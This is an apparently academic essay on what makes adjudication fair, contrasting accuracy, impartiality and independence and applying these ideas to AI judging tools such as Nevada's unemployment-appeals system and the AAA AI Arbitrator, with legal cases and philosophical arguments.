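# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Fair Adjudication by Human and AI Judges

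## What would make a judge's decision fair?

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or a charge between parties by applying rules to facts, with binding effect. Courts, tribunals, private arbitrators and government officials all do it. Some now use AI systems that read the file and draft the ruling, which gives new relevance to an old question in moral and legal philosophy about what must be true of a judge, or of how a judge works, for a decision to be fair. Common answers include accuracy and independence, but a judge can have either without the other.

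A hypothetical worker in Nevada loses a job and claims unemployment benefits. The employer alleges misconduct, the worker denies it, and the state's employment agency refuses the claim. A state employee called a referee hears such appeals, takes evidence from both sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in March 2026 the agency was about to start using a tool run by Google to review everything from the hearing, check it against Nevada law and produce a ruling in about five minutes. A referee would then have to sign off on the ruling, which an agency spokesperson expected to take another 10 to 30 minutes.

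The worker could object to the result for quite different reasons. The referee or the tool may have misread the statute. The referee may have a brother at the firm, the agency's director may have been pressing referees to cut payments, or another referee might have allowed the same appeal.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for fair adjudication if adjudication cannot be fair without it, and sufficient if it guarantees fairness by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) has everyday examples: water and oxygen are necessary for human life, while being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk.

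A quality of the judge is necessary for fair adjudication if every fair decision comes from a judge who has it, and sufficient if every decision by a judge who has it is fair. One fair decision by a judge without the quality shows that it isn't necessary, and one unfair decision by a judge with it shows that it isn't sufficient. Several conditions can each be necessary but sufficient only together, like two keys that are both needed to open a door.

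The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes a reason why something is true from a reason for thinking it is true. Suppose a seminar is good whenever Lambert attends. His contributions may make it good, or he may just be able to tell which seminars will be good, and sit there in silence. "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar" holds in both cases, but his presence is the reason why the seminar was good only in the first case; in the second it is merely a reason for thinking so. Similarly, a judge's secure job may be part of what makes the decision fair, or it may only be evidence that the decision is probably right. If it is only evidence, a system whose accuracy somebody had measured directly could do without it.

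### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

A referee who decides by tossing a coin uses an unfair procedure, even if the coin awards benefit to a worker who has a right to it and the outcome is therefore fair. A referee can also follow a fair procedure, hearing both sides with care, and still reach an unfair outcome by believing a well-forged warning letter.

The philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures into three types by how these two kinds of fairness relate. *Procedural justice* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, sets out the scheme. In perfect procedural justice, a standard independent of the procedure defines the right result, and some procedure is sure to meet it. For example, two people can share a cake by having one cut and the other choose. The cutter expects the other person to take the larger piece, so she cuts evenly, and each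 gets at least half by her own estimate. In imperfect procedural justice, the standard exists but no procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, where the right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and no set of rules achieves that every time. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. Nobody has a prior claim to win a lottery, so whoever wins a properly run draw wins fairly.

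The benefit appeal is a case of imperfect procedural justice, for the same reason as the trial. Before the hearing opens, the worker either did or did not do what the employer alleges, and the statute already sets the consequence in each case. But the referee has to rely on witnesses, who may forget or lie, and on documents, which may go missing, so a referee who follows every rule may still refuse benefit to someone entitled to it. On Rawls's account, such a miscarriage of justice can happen without anyone being at fault.

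This affects whether a machine could take over. If a computer correctly predicted the winning ticket in a lottery, nobody would be entitled to award the prize without holding the draw. But a hearing is at least partly a means to a result that can be described without mentioning the hearing, so there is some case for replacing it with another method that reaches that result more often. The strength of that case depends on whether the hearing is only a means. Rawls wanted trial rules that find the truth as well as possible consistently with the law's other purposes, which allows for conditions besides accuracy. Some decisions are also probably more like the lottery than Rawls's example suggests. Where a statute lets the judge choose among several reasonable penalties, there may be no single right answer for the procedure to reach.

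### The qualities of a judge

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the decision matches what the law and the true facts require. Nobody can look up the true facts, so in practice people measure a proxy. Nevada's contract with Google set a 90 percent success rate, and according to The Nevada Independent, "success" meant that state workers judged the ruling correct nine times out of ten. This measures agreement with the state workers, which equals accuracy only to the extent that the workers are right.

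Errors come in two forms, bias and noise. Bias is error that leans in one direction, for example against one group or kind of party. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases, with no consistent direction. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, illustrates the difference with a shooting range, where a biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye and a noisy team's shots scatter all around it. Suppose two referees each decide 1,000 appeals and get 100 of them wrong. The first makes all 100 mistakes against workers. The second makes 50 against workers and 50 against employers, because they decide similar cases differently on different days. Both are 90 percent accurate, but a worker would have good reason to prefer the second.

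Anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at the back of a target, where the scatter of shots is visible but the bull's-eye is not. If ten referees get the same file and six allow the appeal while four refuse it, at least four of them are wrong, whichever side the law favours. Noise can be very large, as in US asylum cases assigned to judges at random, where one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Bias cannot be measured this way, because ten referees who agree may all share the same bias.

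A judge is impartial if the judge has no stake in the outcome and no inclination to favour either party. Impartiality concerns the judge's relation to the parties and the outcome, whereas bias, as used here, is a pattern in the judge's errors. A referee who owns shares in the employer's firm is not impartial, even if all their rulings are correct.

Independence of judgement is deciding on the merits as the judge sees them, so that nobody else's wishes control the result. Institutional independence is the set of arrangements, such as secure tenure and pay, that protect independence of judgement from governments, parties and others. A judge can have the first without the second. A referee whose director may dismiss anyone who grants too many claims has no institutional independence, but may still, with some courage, decide each case on its merits. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial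 Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals*, an Australian consultation paper, says judges should also be independent of the media and commercial interests, and lists private companies that design AI tools for courts among the possible threats to independence.

Statisticians use "independent" in a different sense. Two decision-makers have independent errors when their mistakes do not tend to fall on the same cases. This kind of independence has nothing to do with anyone's wishes, but it matters a lot for review. If the referee believes the same forged letters that fool the software, the referee's review adds very little.

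### "Competent, independent and impartial"

Human rights law already treats several of these qualities as separate requirements. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty in this area, covers criminal charges and disputes over rights and obligations "in a suit at law". In both, everyone is entitled to a fair and public hearing before a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law" (quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Fair trial and fair hearing rights*).

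Benefit claims fall within this. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007), an interpretation of article 14 by the body that monitors the treaty, counts the determination of social security benefits as a suit at law. The committee does not insist on a tribunal at every stage, only at one stage at least. On that reading an official inside an agency can take the first decision so long as the worker can afterwards reach a body that meets the full standard. (Nevada's rulings can end up in the state's courts, a fact that the agency's director gave as one reason for wanting them accurate.)

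The committee treats competence, independence and impartiality as necessary conditions, with no exceptions. It defines independence largely in institutional terms, through rules on appointment, tenure, pay and dismissal, but also requires actual freedom from political interference. For impartiality, it requires both that judges not let prejudice influence them and that the tribunal appear impartial to a reasonable observer. These three qualities are not sufficient, because the article also requires a fair hearing. For the committee, that includes giving each side the chance to contest the other's arguments and evidence.

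A legal list is weak evidence about morality, and the items on this one overlap. The essay *Why a Human Court*, a study of the right to a fair trial in Europe, treats independence as a prerequisite for impartiality, so the two may not be separate requirements. Accuracy is missing from the list. Competence is the closest item, but lawyers usually use "competent tribunal" to mean one with the authority to hear the case. *Why a Human Court* also describes the fair-trial right in the European Convention on Human Rights as purely procedural, protecting people from arbitrary adjudication but not promising them the correct judgment, though some national systems go further. We would expect roughly this if trials are imperfect procedural justice, since no state could keep a promise that its courts will always be right.

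People disagree about whether such a tribunal has to be human. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, says in the report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that it does.

### Three arrangements of human and machine

An AI system can advise a judge, decide subject to human review, or decide alone. A system that advises is a decision aid, and the person makes the decision. In the other two arrangements the system is an AI judge, because its output is the binding decision, even if a person can review it. Human oversight is a person's power to check an automated decision and to change or stop it. A reviewer overrides the system by departing from what it decided or recommended.

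The labels institutions use don't help much in distinguishing decision aids from AI judges. Nevada's agency and the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, both describe their systems as having a "human in the loop". The Victorian Law Reform Commission uses that phrase only for people who select and guide what goes into a system. It uses "on-the-loop" for people who oversee or correct the result at the end, as the Nevada referee does. A more practical test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing, since an AI judge's decision would then stand, while a decision aid would leave the case undecided.

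Courts are using decision aids as of late 2026. In Los Angeles, about six civil judges have been testing a platform called Learned Hand, which summarizes hundreds of pages of filings and drafts rulings using samples of the judge's own writing. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that the cost is just over $300,000 and that the pilot is expected to run into early 2027. The judges must review and edit every draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

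The American Arbitration Association goes further with its AI Arbitrator. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it handles construction disputes argued entirely on paper, in cases begun after 3 November 2025, and only where both sides opt in. The system summarises each party's case, the parties comment on the summaries, and the system then analyses the claims and drafts an award. According to the association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026), the award is not final until a human arbitrator has reviewed it, made any changes, signed it and issued it. By the do-nothing test, the system is still a decision aid, despite its name. But it does the work from the first summary to the proposed result, and people have begun to litigate over where assistance ends. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first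 court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role.

Nevada's tool belongs in the same category, and its record so far calls for some caution. In its award entry *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation said that decision times had fallen by up to 75 percent. The agency was still testing the tool on old appeals the following March, so that figure can hardly describe live cases. In those tests, the tool had sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, though the director says both faults have been fixed. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, has since written in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that the tool is now in use. His main objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Referees who regularly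 reject the tool's drafts will know that they are slowing down a process the agency built for speed. If they come to sign whatever draft they receive, the tool will be very close to an AI judge in practice, even if it is officially a decision aid.

There are at least serious proposals for AI to decide cases itself. Joanna Smith, a High Court judge in England, told a London conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making, and that it could decide straightforward cases such as parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*).

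The Nevada scheme depends on the referee's signature being a meaningful check. But referees have biases too, so is it justified to have them oversee automated decisions? That depends partly on the signature's purpose. A referee can serve accuracy by catching wrong rulings, or independence by keeping the agency or Google from controlling the result. How exactly do accuracy and independence differ, and how much does the case for human judges rest on each? A more accurate machine could defeat the argument from accuracy, but the argument from independence might still hold.

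## Is an accurate judge a fair judge?

The Nevada worker appeals to get a benefit that the statute grants, and would probably skip the hearing if a correct decision came by mail. So accuracy might be both necessary and sufficient for a judge to be fair.

### The case for accuracy

If the worker did nothing wrong, the law entitles them to the money, and refusing it is unjust even if the referee listened politely. Shaviro argues in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that wanting to minimise injustice is reason enough to want accurate verdicts, even if they never affect anyone's future conduct. It follows that a court should find for whichever party seems more likely to be right, unless one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is nineteen times as regrettable as acquitting a guilty one, and let p be the probability of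 guilt. The expected regret is 19(1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so the court should convict only when p is above 19/20, or 95 percent.

Economists value accuracy for its effects. Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School did the main work on this, beginning with *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994). To apply his method to an agency that licenses a risky activity, suppose a better procedure would prevent 30 wrongly granted licences a year, each causing $20,000 of net harm, and 50 wrong refusals, each losing $5,000 of net benefit. It would also create 10 new wrong refusals, each losing the same $5,000. The yearly gain is $600,000 plus $250,000 minus $50,000, so the procedure is worth having if it costs less than $800,000 a year.

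Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, argues that when courts judge past conduct, accuracy matters because it affects how people behave beforehand. Accurate courts deter harmful acts without discouraging harmless ones. When courts decide compensation, including social insurance claims, accuracy is worth roughly what a cautious person would pay to avoid the risk of a wrong award. Kaplow values truth only for its effects on people's welfare, so his work is hard to use in support of the view that fairness is nothing more than accuracy. He points out that pursuing truth regardless of cost could mean spending the entire national income on one accident claim.

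These calculations are the same whether a person or a machine decides. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Volokh likewise argues that we should evaluate AI judges by their results, not their process. He proposes a Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A computer competes with, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts marks the work without knowing which is the computer's. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. It needn't match the best, because the courts couldn't fill every post with the best judge in the country.

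For questions of law, Volokh would have the panel rate how persuasive each opinion is. He reasons that if an opinion persuades an expert, the expert has concluded that its result is correct. That inference seems too quick, because experts can find a wrong opinion persuasive, and a system built to persuade might get good at writing such opinions. Volokh wants a different test for findings of fact, which account for much of the difficulty in a benefit appeal.

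In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) describes three possible ways to show that a machine is more accurate than a human judge. He calls them consensus, comparison and process.

On the consensus path, everyone concerned simply agrees that the machine is better. This has happened in baseball, where human umpires get about 8 percent of ball and strike calls wrong, and even opponents of robot umpires concede that the machines are more accurate. Hasday gives a formula for when such agreement can form. Out of every 100 cases, let A be the number with an answer that every judge would accept after a full review, and B the number where disagreement would persist. Let C and D be the shares of the clear cases that humans and machines respectively get wrong. Agreement is possible if

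A × (C − D) > B.

The left side is the machine's advantage on the clear cases. The right side is the most it could lose on the others, if it got them all wrong and the human got them all right. With 95 clear pitches, 5 unclear ones, a human error rate of 8 percent and a machine that makes no errors on the clear pitches, the advantage is 7.6, which is more than 5. Courts are less promising. If 70 benefit appeals in 100 were clear, even a machine that made no errors on those would pass only if referees got more than 43 percent of them wrong.

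Baseball also shows that accuracy can only be measured against an agreed standard. Under the written rule, the strike zone is three-dimensional, so a pitch that clips the back of it is arguably a strike, but players and fans expect the umpire to call a ball. The league reprogrammed its machines with a two-dimensional zone, contrary to its rulebook. This made the machines more accurate only if the rule is what players and fans expect rather than what the text says. Judges have the same argument about statutes.

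The comparison path replaces agreement with a measurement. Hasday suggests testing how well a machine matches the decisions of appeal judges. This test has the same weakness as Nevada's 90 percent target, because a machine would get credit for copying the appeal judges' mistakes.

According to *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, the process path relies on the Condorcet Jury Theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of nine about 73 percent. A machine that reliably reproduced the majority view of many qualified judges would therefore be more accurate than a typical single judge. But the theorem doesn't apply if the judges all misread the statute in the same way, and if each is right less than half the time, adding judges makes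 the majority less likely to be right.

Hasday thinks the usual objections to robot judges are really doubts about accuracy. People who object that the system is opaque would have little need to look inside if they knew its answer was right, and a system that copied the biases of past judges would be making errors. If he is right, the losing party should have nothing to complain about when the decision is correct.

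### A correct conviction by an interested judge

In the 1920s Ohio let village mayors try people from anywhere in the county for alcohol offences without a jury. The village of North College Hill had 1,104 inhabitants, in a county of more than half a million. The village's "liquor court" collected over $20,000 in fines between May and December 1923, of which $4,471.25 went to the village's general funds. Mayor Pugh had said he would keep the court going if the village needed the money. He also earned $696.35 from these cases in that period, on top of his salary, in costs that he collected only from people he convicted.

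Pugh convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. Pugh's share was $12. When *Tumey v. Ohio* reached the US Supreme Court in 1927, the state argued that Tumey had no grounds for complaint because the evidence clearly showed his guilt and $100 was the minimum fine. Chief Justice Taft rejected this argument, writing that Tumey "had the right to have an impartial judge" whatever the evidence against him, and the Court reversed the judgment.

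American appeal courts normally leave a conviction in place if a mistake at the trial was harmless, meaning that it made no difference to the verdict. They make an exception for structural errors, which require reversal without proof that they affected the verdict. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Supreme Court listed trial before a judge who was not impartial as a structural error.

If the state was right about the evidence, Pugh's decision was accurate but the trial was still unfair, so a correct decision is not enough for fairness. Volokh's panel would not have caught the problem, since experts reading this ruling alongside ten others would have seen a guilty man receiving the minimum fine. A test across hundreds of Pugh's cases might have revealed a lean towards conviction, but it would not have shown what was wrong with Tumey's trial.

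### Is the ban on interested judges only a way to reduce error?

A defender of accuracy can reply that *Tumey* is about accuracy, because a rule against interested judges prevents mistakes. Judges who profit from convictions will probably convict more innocent people. In *In re Murchison* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the law tries "to prevent even the probability of unfairness". On this view, the mayor's $12, like Lambert's silent presence at the seminar, is a reason to think the decision may be unfair, but not what makes it unfair.

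The reply explains why Taft asked whether the arrangement offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge", even though he accepted that some mayors would not let $12 influence them. His question makes sense if nobody can tell those mayors from the rest. The reply also explains why Tumey did not have to prove that the money had any effect. A small bias in how a judge weighs testimony does not show in the record, and the Ohio courts could set aside a mayor's view of the evidence only if it was plainly untenable.

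The rule's limits and later extension are also what one would expect if the worry is about how many errors an interest is likely to cause. Taft made an exception for trivial sums and left kinship and remote interests mostly to legislatures. Where the temptation was substantial, the U.S. Supreme Court later extended the rule, in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), to a mayor whose court funded much of the town's budget but not his own pay. The older English common law fits this explanation less well, since by Taft's account it objected to any financial interest, however small.

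So the reply gives a good reason for a legal system to have the rule. It explains less well what Tumey himself could complain about if he was plainly guilty. Someone who defends accuracy has to say that Tumey had no real grievance and that the Court freed him for the benefit of other defendants.

The reply also has little evidence behind it. Taft cited no comparison between the conviction rates of mayors who earned fees and those of judges on fixed salaries. Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, is suspicious of a similar argument, that forbidding officials to frame innocent people must be useful in the long run. He thinks people who argue this way start from the conviction that framing is wrong and infer that banning it must have good effects, without having observed any. People who make the reply may be reasoning about interested judges in the same way, although it is plausible that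 money influences people.

AI makes the disagreement more practical because a state could test a system's accuracy on thousands of old appeals. Nobody has measured human judges' accuracy directly, so an interest in the case is often the best available evidence of error. Suppose an employer supplies a system that gets 97 percent of the old appeals right, compared with 90 percent for referees, and its errors are not biased towards employers. Suppose also that the state keeps a locked copy, so the employer can't alter the system after the test. If the ban exists only to reduce error, the state has no reason to apply it here. If a worker would still be right to object that the judge belongs to the other side, the objection is about something besides accuracy, and independence is the obvious candidate.

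### The gatecrasher

An accurate verdict can seem unfair even when the judge has no stake in the outcome. The philosopher Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid for admission. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. They issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether A paid or climbed over the fence. On these facts, the probability that A did not pay is .501, and a civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not, so A apparently has to pay.

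Suppose that admission costs $10 and the organisers sue all 1,000 spectators for it. The court will be right in 501 cases if it finds against everybody and in 499 if it dismisses every claim. Finding against everybody is therefore more accurate, but it gives the organisers $10,000 on top of the $4,990 they took at the gate, when the event should have earned them $10,000 in total.

A margin of two cases in a thousand is small, but a larger margin wouldn't solve the problem. If only 10 people had paid, a court that found against everybody would be right 99 percent of the time, above the 90 percent that Nevada asked of Google. But there would still be no evidence against A in particular.

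Shaviro's principle of ruling for the party more likely to be right would make A pay. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) disagrees because a judgment based on probabilities alone seems to offend deep-rooted ideas of fairness in such a case. The article considers the problem especially serious when the numbers don't provide a coherent account of what happened.

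Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence must have the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If an honest witness saw A climb the fence and testifies to it, A's climbing caused the testimony. The headcount has no such connection to what A did, so a verdict based on it would be correct only by luck.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher look instead at what would have happened if A had paid. The witness would probably not have reported seeing A on the fence, so the testimony is sensitive to the truth. The headcount is not sensitive, because it would have been almost the same. Cohen's exact figures complicate this, because if A had paid, 500 people would have paid, the probability would have been exactly .5, and the organisers would have lost.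 The problem does not arise if only 10 people paid. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should care about sensitivity because it affects incentives, not for its own sake. If A will be liable because of what other spectators did, A has no reason to pay.

Kaplow gives an extreme example of the incentive problem. Wardens give out parking tickets at random, whether or not the driver has paid, and the courts decide each case by flipping a coin. Paying the meter has no effect on the expected penalty, so nobody pays. Every driver found liable is therefore guilty, and the ratio of mistaken to correct findings of liability is zero. Half of the guilty go free, so accuracy in this report's sense is 50 percent. Now suppose the courts replace the coin with a judge who finds against everybody without listening. Drivers still have no reason to pay, so they are all guilty and the judge is right 100 percent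 of the time.

That judge is clearly unfair, because a driver who had paid would also have lost. A defender of accuracy could widen the definition to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. This change is reasonable, and it makes the parking judge count as inaccurate, but it also means that a judge's record is not enough to establish fairness.

These explanations count against some AI judges. A system might learn from past appeals that workers dismissed by casinos nearly always lose, and refuse a casino worker's appeal for that reason. Thomson's objection and Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's both apply, because the worker's conduct did not produce the statistic and the system would have refused the appeal even if the worker had done nothing wrong. If the system instead refuses the appeal because of a supervisor's note written on the day and a shift record that confirms it, its evidence has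 the right connection to what the worker did. The system may have learned to assess such documents from correlations in its training data, but referees also learn from earlier cases which documents to trust. The objections concern the basis for the decision in the particular case, so they also apply to a referee who assumes that casino workers are usually lying.

Testing can help show what an AI system based its decision on, which is often hard to tell. Developers can change the employer from a casino to a hospital, keep the rest of the file the same and rerun the appeal. If the type of employer is legally irrelevant but the result changes, something is wrong. A human referee can't hear the same appeal twice with a fresh mind. The test shows whether the decision responds to the file, but not whether the file is true, so it wouldn't detect a forged warning letter.

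### How much accuracy does fairness need?

A fair hearing can reach the wrong answer, for example when the judge believes a forged letter. But fairness must require some effort to find the right answer, because otherwise it would be fair to decide a case by tossing a coin.

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, discusses how accurate trials must be in a chapter called "Principle, Policy, Procedure". Suppose that juries of 25 would be slightly more accurate than juries of 12, but much more expensive. Dworkin thinks that even if innocent people have a right not to be convicted, they don't have a right to the larger jury. A right to the most accurate procedure possible would stop a society from spending money on better roads as long as more spending could make its trials more accurate.

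Dworkin also rejects the opposite extreme, which he illustrates with an imaginary "cost-efficient society". Its officials may never convict someone they know to be innocent, even if the public would benefit. But they choose trial procedures by cost-benefit analysis, weighing the suffering of people convicted by mistake against the money saved. Dworkin finds this inconsistent. An absolute ban on framing people makes sense only if unjust punishment involves a special injury, which he calls moral harm, beyond the "bare harm" of pain, frustration and lost liberty. Yet the officials count only the bare harm in their analysis. If they wrongly execute a sick old man for treason, the moral harm is very great, even though the bare harm may be small because he had little time left.

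If a mistaken conviction also causes moral harm, Dworkin has to explain why risking one is less bad than framing somebody. He answers that a rule of evidence adopted in advance can treat everyone as equals, because before anyone is accused each person shares both the risk of a mistaken conviction and the savings from the rule. Framing picks out one person for an injury that nobody else risks. The argument is weaker where some people are much more likely than others to be charged, and Dworkin accepts that a great difference in that likelihood could make the majority's choice of rules unfair.

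From this he derives a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and a right to consistency, so that the law gives that risk no less weight in one person's case than in others. Neither right requires a fixed level of accuracy. A court that refuses a rule that would improve accuracy at no cost gives almost no weight to the risk of injustice, but one that refuses a very expensive improvement may still give that risk great weight.

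The same rights apply to benefit claims. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop someone's social security payments without first holding an evidentiary hearing. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Dworkin objects that the Court seems to have counted only the bare harm of losing the money. He argues that once Congress has decided who should receive a benefit, those people have a right to it, and taking it away by mistake is an injustice as well as a loss. He does not say that the result was wrong.

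Kaplow would regard the added weight as a mistake. If moral harm matters apart from anyone's well-being, then reducing it will sometimes make people worse off and nobody better off. He compares such goals to improving a score on a "scorecard in the sky". Dworkin supports the opposite view with the example of a person executed for murder decades ago who turns out to have been innocent. On learning this, most of us would think that the world had gone worse than we had believed, even if nobody alive suffered from it. Kaplow is right that Dworkin offers no scale for weighing moral harm against money. But anyone who thinks that framing an innocent person would be wrong even if it increased welfare already accepts that welfare is not all that matters, and it would be odd to accept this for deliberate injustice but deny it for careless injustice.

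Dworkin wrote with juries and hearings in mind, but his account also applies to AI. The accuracy that people can demand depends on what improvement would cost, so they can demand more as improvement gets cheaper. If an AI system could reduce wrong decisions on benefit appeals from 10 in 100 to 4 in 100 for a few dollars per appeal, a state that kept the old method would need a good reason besides expense.

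One good reason would be that the remaining errors fall more heavily on one group. Suppose that a tenth of workers file their appeals in Spanish, and that the system gets 15 percent of those appeals wrong but fewer than 3 percent of the others. Its overall error rate is still only about 4 percent. But the Spanish speakers were better off with the referees, who got 10 percent wrong in both groups. Dworkin's principle of equality forbids a government to deliberately impose a much greater risk of moral harm on some citizens than on others, and a state that knew these figures and switched every appeal to the system would be doing that. The state could leave the Spanish appeals with the referees, but it would know to do so only if someone had measured each group's error rate.

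## How does independence of judgement differ from accuracy?

A worker who objects to having the employer's own system as judge, even though it is right 97 percent of the time, is objecting to something other than its error rate. The worker might say that the system isn't independent, but lawyers, political scientists and statisticians use "independence" to mean at least four different properties, and a judge can have some of them without the others.

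### Four things called independence

Nobody wants judges to be free from every influence, so a defender of judicial independence has to say which influences judges should resist. Alex Kozinski, then a US federal appeal judge, jokingly wondered in print whether he could show his independence by dressing as Ronald McDonald in court, or by writing his opinions in law French, the old dialect of English lawyers. Ferejohn and Kramer (2002), in *Independent Judges, Dependent Judiciary*, treat this as a serious question. They found commentators defending "decisional", "branch", "procedural", "administrative" and "personal" independence. Burbank, in *What Do We Mean by "Judicial Independence"?*, says the scholarly literatures on the subject do not engage with each other.

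Discussions of independence are confusing partly because some writers are describing courts and others are describing judges. Institutional independence is a feature of the arrangements around a judge. US federal judges hold office for life and Congress may not cut their pay, so they are hard to threaten individually. But Congress controls the courts' budget and jurisdiction, which is why Ferejohn and Kramer speak of independent judges in a dependent judiciary. Zagel and Winkler point out in *The Independence of Judges* that people who write about structural protections seldom write about an individual judge's independence.

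A judge may also have protections and not use them. Greenhouse (2008), in *Independence*, recalls what Justice Stephen Breyer called "telephone justice", in which a party boss tells a captive judge how to rule. That judge might have a job for life. *What Is Judicial Independence?* cites a 2003 study by Herron and Randazzo, which found that postcommunist high courts behaved less independently where the rules insulated them better from the executive. The rules alone are therefore poor evidence of how judges decide. The finding doesn't show that the protections did harm, since a government that controls its judges by telephone can still give them excellent protections on paper.

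Impartiality differs from both accuracy and independence of judgement. Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a passage that treats independence as the institutional framework that secures impartiality, which leaves out independence of judgement. An impartial judge may still rule whichever way the ministry asks, in which case the ministry controls the result. A judge who detests landlords but takes instructions from nobody is independent but not impartial.

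Independence of judgement is also different from having independent errors. Two judges who have never taken an order have independence of judgement, but they may both have learned tax law from the same mistaken textbook, and they will then get the same cases wrong. Two judges who take bribes from rival gangs lack independence of judgement, yet their errors may be roughly independent because the bribes may lead them to go wrong in quite different cases.

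### Averages and counterfactuals

A little notation makes the contrast with accuracy exact. Let m be the merits of a case as they stand before the judge, meaning the applicable law and the evidence. Let w be what some outsider wants, and d(m, w) the judge's decision. Let c be the correct decision, given the law and the true facts. Accuracy is the probability

P[d(m, w) = c],

taken over the cases and wishes that actually come up. The judge is independent of the outsider if

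d(m, w) = d(m, w′) for every m and every pair of wishes w and w′.

Accuracy measures how often a judge's actual decisions are right, while independence depends on what the judge would have decided if an outsider had wanted something else. A judge can have either without the other. One who always obeys a ministry is perfectly accurate as long as the ministry wants the right result, and one who misreads every statute without outside influence is independent but may never be right. Cameron (2002), in *Judicial Independence*, also treats independence as a question of who has power over the judge, which researchers can investigate.

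The merits have to stay fixed in this comparison because outsiders may properly change them. As Ferejohn and Kramer say, everyone agrees that judges should follow the legislature when it changes the law. The US Congress can even change the law that governs a case already under way, though it can't order courts to reopen final judgments. A party who wants to win can find another witness. In these examples, the outsider's wish affects the decision only through the law or the evidence. Ferejohn and Kramer's rough test for improper influence is whether a lawyer could openly give the reason in a brief or oral argument. A lawyer could tell the court that a statute had changed, but not that a minister would be grateful for a particular ruling.

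Other people's wishes have to stay fixed too. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's test for whether one agent is subject to another's will. The test is whether the second agent would succeed in interfering if they decided to, with everything else held as constant as possible, including what everybody else wants. For example, a minister may want to telephone a timid judge, but a judicial council screens the judge's calls and would stop this one. With the council's wishes held constant, the minister would fail, so the judge is independent of the minister in this respect.

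It also matters when a party wants different rulings. The employer can't change the state's locked copy of its system today, but if it had wanted different rulings while building the system, the rulings might well have been different. The same goes for a president who can't dismiss a judge but chose one whose views were well known.

### Three judges with the same accuracy

Three judges each decide 1,000 disputes between the state and its citizens. Each side deserves to win 500 of each judge's cases.

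| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions against citizens | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions against the state | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total wins for the state | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Judges A and B differ in the same way as the two benefit referees with equal error rates. The table does not show that Judge C would obey the ministry if it called, which it has not yet done.

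Judge B's record is strong evidence of bias to anyone who knows the right answers. A citizen with a good case loses one time in five before B and one time in ten before A. If each of B's errors had been equally likely to favour the state or the citizen, the chance of all 100 favouring the state would be less than one in 10^30. Even without the right answers, random assignment of cases would expose a problem, because the gap between the state's 600 wins before B and 500 before A is too large to be due to chance, but the gap wouldn't show which judge was at fault.

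However, the record doesn't show why B errs. B may be obeying the ministry or may trust officials over other people, or citizens may come without lawyers and present good cases badly. If B trusts officials and would rule the same way whatever the ministry wanted, B is biased but independent.

Judge C's record is identical to Judge A's. Even a million more cases like these wouldn't distinguish them, because the ministry made no request in any of them. In the notation above, the record contains many values of d(m, silence) and none of d(m, call). Unless someone tests C with a fake call from the ministry, evidence about C has to come from elsewhere, such as who can dismiss C and what happened to the last judge who ruled against the government. Institutional independence matters partly because it provides this kind of evidence, though imperfectly.

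A defender of accuracy can still find fault with C by looking ahead. If the ministry called about every case and always asked to win, C would be right only in the 500 cases that the state deserved to win. If q is the probability that it starts doing so, C's expected accuracy is

0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.9 − 0.4q.

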